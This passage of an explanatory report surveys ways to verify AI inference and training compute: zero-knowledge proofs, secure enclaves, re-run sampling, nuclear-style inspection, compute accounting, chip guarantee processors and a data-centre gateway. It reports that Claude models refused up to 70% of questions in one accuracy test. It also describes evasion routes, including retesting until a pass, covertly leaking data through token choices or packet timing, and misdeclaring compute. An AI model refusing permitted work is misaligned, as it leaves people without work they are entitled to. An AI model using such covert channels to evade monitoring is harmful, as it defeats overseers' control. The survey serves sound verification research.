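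*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a rival system in the same month. On one GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds at a cost of about 6 cents. Making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable can also prove a 16,384-token sequence in under seven minutes.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a company's secret weights. The leak doesn't matter for an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A customer can also recompute the commitment from the published weights to confirm that it belongs to the right model.

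#### Does the proof cover the model that answered?

Computers that run AI models round their calculations, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

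The whole-number version behaves slightly differently from the original. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A whole-number version can still be about as capable, and for two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the provider has to give customers the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test it too, or the proof will be about a slightly different model from the one the bank uses.

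The two systems also prove different things about a reply. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but uses a looser rule, which probably makes it easier for text from a very similar model to pass. FlashProve also does not check the random choices that vary a chatbot's replies, and if a provider cuts a reply off early, the shortened reply still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop.

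*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the provider's normal software unchanged. The system allows for small rounding differences at each step of the calculation, covers random choices, and can keep hidden instructions and reasoning secret. In trials on five models, its checks rejected none of several million honest calculations. The rate of missed cheating matters as much to customers, because any allowance for rounding also gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

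#### Proving only a sample

Few customers would pay 70 times the normal price for every answer. But FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the bank could save all its replies and later demand proofs for only a random sample. As with token bills, 300 random checks would very probably catch a provider that used the wrong model for 1% of its replies.

At 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove 300 full-length requests in about 47 minutes, and the bank's computer would need about 85 minutes to check them. If the provider proved one reply in a thousand, its total computing would rise by 7% to 9%. Proofs are therefore practical for spot checks if the provider cannot predict which replies the bank will choose.

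### Re-running a sample of answers

A third method is to give the same question to the same model again and compare the answers. This takes about as much computation as the original answer and doesn't require special chips or new mathematics. But whoever runs the check needs the model's weights, so the bank can do it itself if the model is open but has to rely on an auditor the provider trusts if the model is secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running work in a data centre that both sides trust, and call this "a tall order" for rival states.

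Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same question can produce different answers even when the model always picks the most likely token, which also complicates the comparison. Special software can make the results repeatable. An early version reduced speed by about 20%, but newer ones apparently lose very little.

| Method | Who can verify? | What must they trust? | Extra cost | Largest model shown |
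|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Anyone with the signed result | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the enclave's program | Under 5% in speed on GPUs, according to Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone with an ordinary computer | The cryptography and the checking program | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time for each proved answer with FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights |
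| Re-running a sample | Whoever holds the weights | For everyone else, the person who re-runs the answers | About one extra run for each sampled answer | Any model the checker can run |

For most business customers, an enclave is probably the best choice for now. Its overhead is low enough to cover every answer, and it can protect the auditor's questions as well as the weights. Proofs are more useful when the parties do not trust the same chip maker, or when an attestation has to remain convincing for many years. FlashProve uses hash functions, which Anthropic says protect it even against quantum computers, while *NanoZK* relies on an older kind of mathematics that a quantum computer could break. A provider could also use enclaves for everyday work and check them with occasional proofs.

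### A genuine result from a poor test

A valid signature or proof shows that a particular calculation was run, but it may have been the wrong calculation. An enclave would have signed the reversed fairness score that Li and colleagues' faulty software produced, and a zero-knowledge proof of that calculation would have been valid. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of testing them is still at an early stage.

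A poor test is harder to notice when its questions are secret. In the double-blind trial, neither Google nor the public could look for badly written questions. Under *Attestable Audits*, the regulator at least sees the test in advance. An auditor could also publish the questions once it no longer needs them, and anyone could then compare them with the hash in the log.

A provider might also repeat a test until its model passes. Many models answer with some randomness. If a model passes a test 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and the enclave's signature on that pass would be genuine. The bank should therefore check for failed attempts too, so the log has to include every run. The enclave should publish each score before the provider learns it.

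A hash of the weights also stays the same when the provider gives a tested model access to the web or a company's files. The signed statement would have to cover those tools and settings too, and the auditor would have to test the model with them.

Enclaves and proofs identify the model behind a particular answer, but they don't reveal what else the provider is running. A company could prove which model produced every answer it sends to customers while training a new model on chips that nobody else knows about. That may not matter to a bank that cares only about the answers it receives, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether a company uses an untested model internally. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen of them build on technology already on the market, but none was adequate against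 a state that ran the models itself and wanted to cheat. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that re-running samples or checking proofs must be combined with measures to account for undeclared computing.

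## How could rival companies or states verify each other's AI?

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each then needs to know about all of the other's large training runs, and a proof about one declared model can't rule out undeclared runs. Each state's inspectors would have to put measuring equipment inside the other's data centres.

The inspection equipment sits in a building the host controls, so the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give false readings. The host worries that the inspectors have rigged it to send out secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe the same difficulty in nuclear inspections. They consider either fear fairly easy to deal with alone, but dealing with both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine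 the equipment in private.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

An inspector who could measure a warhead freely might learn how to build one. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by using electronics and procedures that process the detector's full measurement but show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began building a device that analyses the gamma rays from a piece of plutonium and shows only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and later improved its accuracy.

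Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides agree on a threshold, the host knows exactly which fakes would pass. A lump of the right plutonium would pass the isotope test even if it did not come from a warhead.

Good equipment is also of little use if the inspectors don't understand the building. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, their hosts would not give them plans of the facility or discuss how the warhead containers were made. So the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool their radiation detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors and hosts should agree on detailed procedures well before any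 visit.

MacArthur and colleagues suggest a way to settle which side examines the inspection equipment last. The two sides design the equipment together, and the host checks several identical copies in private. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the inspection and take at least one other home to disassemble.

Suppose a host rigs some of ten copies, and inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home and pull apart. The host succeeds only if the first is rigged and the second is clean. Its best strategy is to rig five, which works 28% of the time. If the inspectors take two copies home, the host's best chance falls to 17.5%. These figures assume that pulling a rigged copy apart always exposes the rigging, and that nobody can swap copies after the choice. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding all the copies could be cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical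 side of random selection was not well understood.

### A warhead test that never records the secret

An information barrier measures the secret and then has to hide it. Glaser and colleagues looked for a test in which the equipment never records the secret. They explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If each bucket started with 5,312 marbles and each bag held 40, he finds 5,352 in both. He knows the bags match, but he can't work out the 40 because he never learned the 5,312.

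*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes the warhead version, in which neutrons take the place of marbles. The host wants to show that a warhead has the same design as a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile themselves. A beam of neutrons hits each warhead, and detectors behind the warhead count how many get through.

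Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 600 with a genuine warhead in the way. The host secretly preloads the detector with a count of 400. A genuine warhead then brings the total to about 1,000, the same as a detector with no preload would count with no warhead, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A fake that lets 700 through brings the total to 1,100.

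The host could try to hide the fake by preloading its detector with 300, but the inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind which warhead. Half the time, they will put the detector with 300 behind the reference warhead and the one with 400 behind the fake, and get totals of 900 and 1,100. In Glaser (2015), the inspectors' confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five. A host that cheats also risks its secrets, because mismatched totals can reveal something about the design.

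In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Neutrons left bubbles in the detectors, which the researchers counted, so there were no detector electronics to tamper with. An arrangement identical to the reference gave only random scatter, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests. They used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

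The AI treaty needs a different method, because inspectors have no reference object to compare with a year of computing. They have to find out what many thousands of chips were doing.

### Making the declarations add up

Inspectors can count AI chips, and each chip can do only so much work in an hour. In compute accounting, the host declares its chips and everything they did. The inspectors check that the declared work adds up to roughly what the chips could have done, then re-run a random sample of it to see whether the declarations are true.

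A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the host declares 4 million for training a permitted model, 2.5 million for serving customers and 500,000 for repairs and idle time. That leaves 200,000 unexplained. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the unexplained hours are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. One data centre would need almost thirty years of such monthly gaps to reach the treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, but a state with thirty such data centres could reach it in a year by pooling the gaps.

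A careful cheat would account for all of its chips' time by overstating how much the permitted work used. For example, it could declare that a permitted model took 4 million chip-hours when it took 3 million, and use the other 1 million for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several signs that could reveal this. The declared work would seem unnecessarily slow when inspectors repeated part of it, and the chips might have used more electricity than that work required. The cheat might also invent records of training that never happened, which would take further tests to detect.

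The host will not want to hand over its models and data for the re-runs. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small computing clusters that both sides guard. The inspectors can trust the result because they supply and protect the chips, while the host controls the doors and cables, so it knows that only a short answer gets out. The paper lists building such clusters among the problems still to be solved.

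Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that avoids looking at the host's code. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

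### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared work happened as described
- confirm that it followed the rules
- confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres

A cheat will exploit whichever verification task inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing misuse of a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a cheating state will build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

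| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The most detailed record of what each chip did | Very hard to secure, and may require new chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | A check on the data the chips exchange, using separate equipment | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | A separate estimate of how hard the chips worked | Imprecise, and probably needs a cluster both sides trust |
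| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from insiders, with little new technology | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people who would never come forward | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the host's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

The first layer would reveal the most but may take longest to make reliable, because hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The next two layers avoid much of this problem because inspectors can add taps and sensors to chips already in use, and the makers of that equipment can put security ahead of speed.

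The last three layers could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. But if a state confines the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, even if each person is still as likely to report it. Baker and colleagues also warn that as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is doing.

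### A guard inside the chip's case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second, simpler processor in the same sealed case as each AI chip. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign statements about it. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train", without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the case, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip.

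The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as check compliance. For example, it might block a very large training job that has no licence, or disable the chip unless the owner installs updated rules every three months. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together.

Enforcement would make inspectors' work much easier, but a state might reasonably refuse to let rivals switch off its chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which protects a state from a single hostile rival but not from a group of them.

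Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early ones may be less secure. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would still have to trust the same processor, and publishing even a perfect design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chip manufacturing, which found none sufficient by itself against a highly capable adversary.

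### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid that problem with a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway is supposed to make it impractical to get a forbidden model out without leaving evidence, though it doesn't stop the host from training one inside.

1. Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with some numbers that the sender can choose freely. The host could hide a message in them, so the gateway replaces them with random ones. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.
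2. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The host has to keep the contents.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The host supplies the matching contents to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the contents to the inspectors.

Each side has reason to suspect the other's equipment at every step. For example, either side could hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice, and the gateway combines the two. If the host picks 1011 and the inspectors pick 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. Both sides can watch the outgoing packets to confirm that the gateway used the agreed numbers.

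The inspectors rely on the processor that computes the hashes, but the host might fear that this processor also sends out secrets. The cable to the inspectors therefore passes through an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre into two identical signals. The host gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can recompute each hash to check that nothing else was sent.

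The processor could still hide a message in the exact timing of its signals. To prevent this, a device that the host controls forwards the hashes at regular intervals. The inspectors might worry that this device changes the hashes, so a second splitter gives them a copy of the device's output.

The two sides never have to trust the same processor in this design, because a side that distrusts a processor can watch its output. Both sides do have to trust the splitters, but these are simple parts that compute nothing. Gustavus Simmons achieved something similar in his nuclear test sensors with a chain of signatures.

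#### What the gateway would miss

The design does not cover undeclared data centres, so a state could put an untampered gateway on every site it declares and train the forbidden model somewhere else. The gateway also monitors only its own cables, so someone has to make sure that nobody carries a disk out of the building or sends data by radio or through the power lines.

Some information could still leak through the gateway. An AI model often has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the host could hide a message in the choice among them. Re-running the model catches most of this, but small rounding differences leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think software that gives exactly repeatable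 results could close most of this gap. The host could also leak information by faking hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day, so extracting the same model that way would take millions of years.

Even very small leaks matter if the forbidden work has a short result, as when a host secretly runs a long simulation and needs to send out only a few numbers. Cankaya and colleagues accept that trying to stop every leak is probably futile, so inspectors would also have to monitor how heavily the chips are being used.

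Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and say it could be tested on a single AI server. A system for a whole data centre would cost far more, and they want security specialists to attack it first.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival AI companies have publicly tested each other's models once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. Both relaxed some safeguards around their models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

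OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one factual accuracy test, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. That finding is more believable than the same praise from OpenAI, because a company has little reason to praise a competitor.

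The exchange could not have verified compliance with a treaty, or even with a promise about training, because neither company saw the other's weights, unreleased models or computing records. Each company also designed its tests with its own models in mind, which made the comparisons uneven. Outsiders could have run many of the same tests on the public models, though not with the safeguards relaxed.

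OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026, as The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and barred each company from keeping the other's data. Without that last term, the tester could train its own models on the answers, and the company being tested could train on the questions.

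Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed. That same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). No second exchange appears to have been published.

Rivals have different biases from hired auditors. A competitor may win customers by exposing a flaw, so it has a reason to look hard and perhaps to exaggerate. But when two rivals test each other, each can punish a harsh report with one of its own, so both may be lenient. They could reduce both risks by letting someone else repeat the tests.

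### Would this work between hostile states?

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the verification methods they examined still need years of research, and the fourth AI Assurance Level depends on several of them. They argue that inspectors can make up for missing technology with more access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there, all of which is possible now. But states guard their AI data centres closely, and the less the technology can do, the more states would have to let foreign inspectors see.

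States may also object that a list of data centres would show an enemy where to strike. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider the contents of the data centres more sensitive than the locations, so their plan keeps models and code inside secure equipment. The cost of that equipment is a more serious objection. Precise accounting might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Using one for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but would make cheating easier.

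Hidden data centres are probably the most serious problem. Satellites could miss a site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, would rather track the chips, because few factories can make advanced ones. Inspectors would register each chip when it leaves the factory and later ask to see a random sample. As with token bills, a few hundred random requests would very probably expose a state that had moved 1% of its registered chips to a secret site.

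This works only for chips on the register. Inspectors would have to trace the millions that companies have already bought, and a state that makes its own chips might keep some factories secret. A secret site also needs fewer chips to be dangerous as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in three years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't enforce a fixed limit forever. They see it as a way to keep watch on the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences against what it can do.

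Inspectors will also find things they can't explain, such as a power reading that is slightly too high. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary halt at the data centre only if doubts remain. A host that refuses to cooperate could be treated as if it had broken the agreement, as in nuclear inspections. The two states would still have to decide in advance how much doubt justifies each step.

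Verification is easier between two companies in the same country. Their suppliers keep records, their staff move between them, and a court can order them to produce documents, so a large data centre would be hard to hide for long. They could test the gateway on a single server, with each company's engineers trying to cheat the other's equipment.
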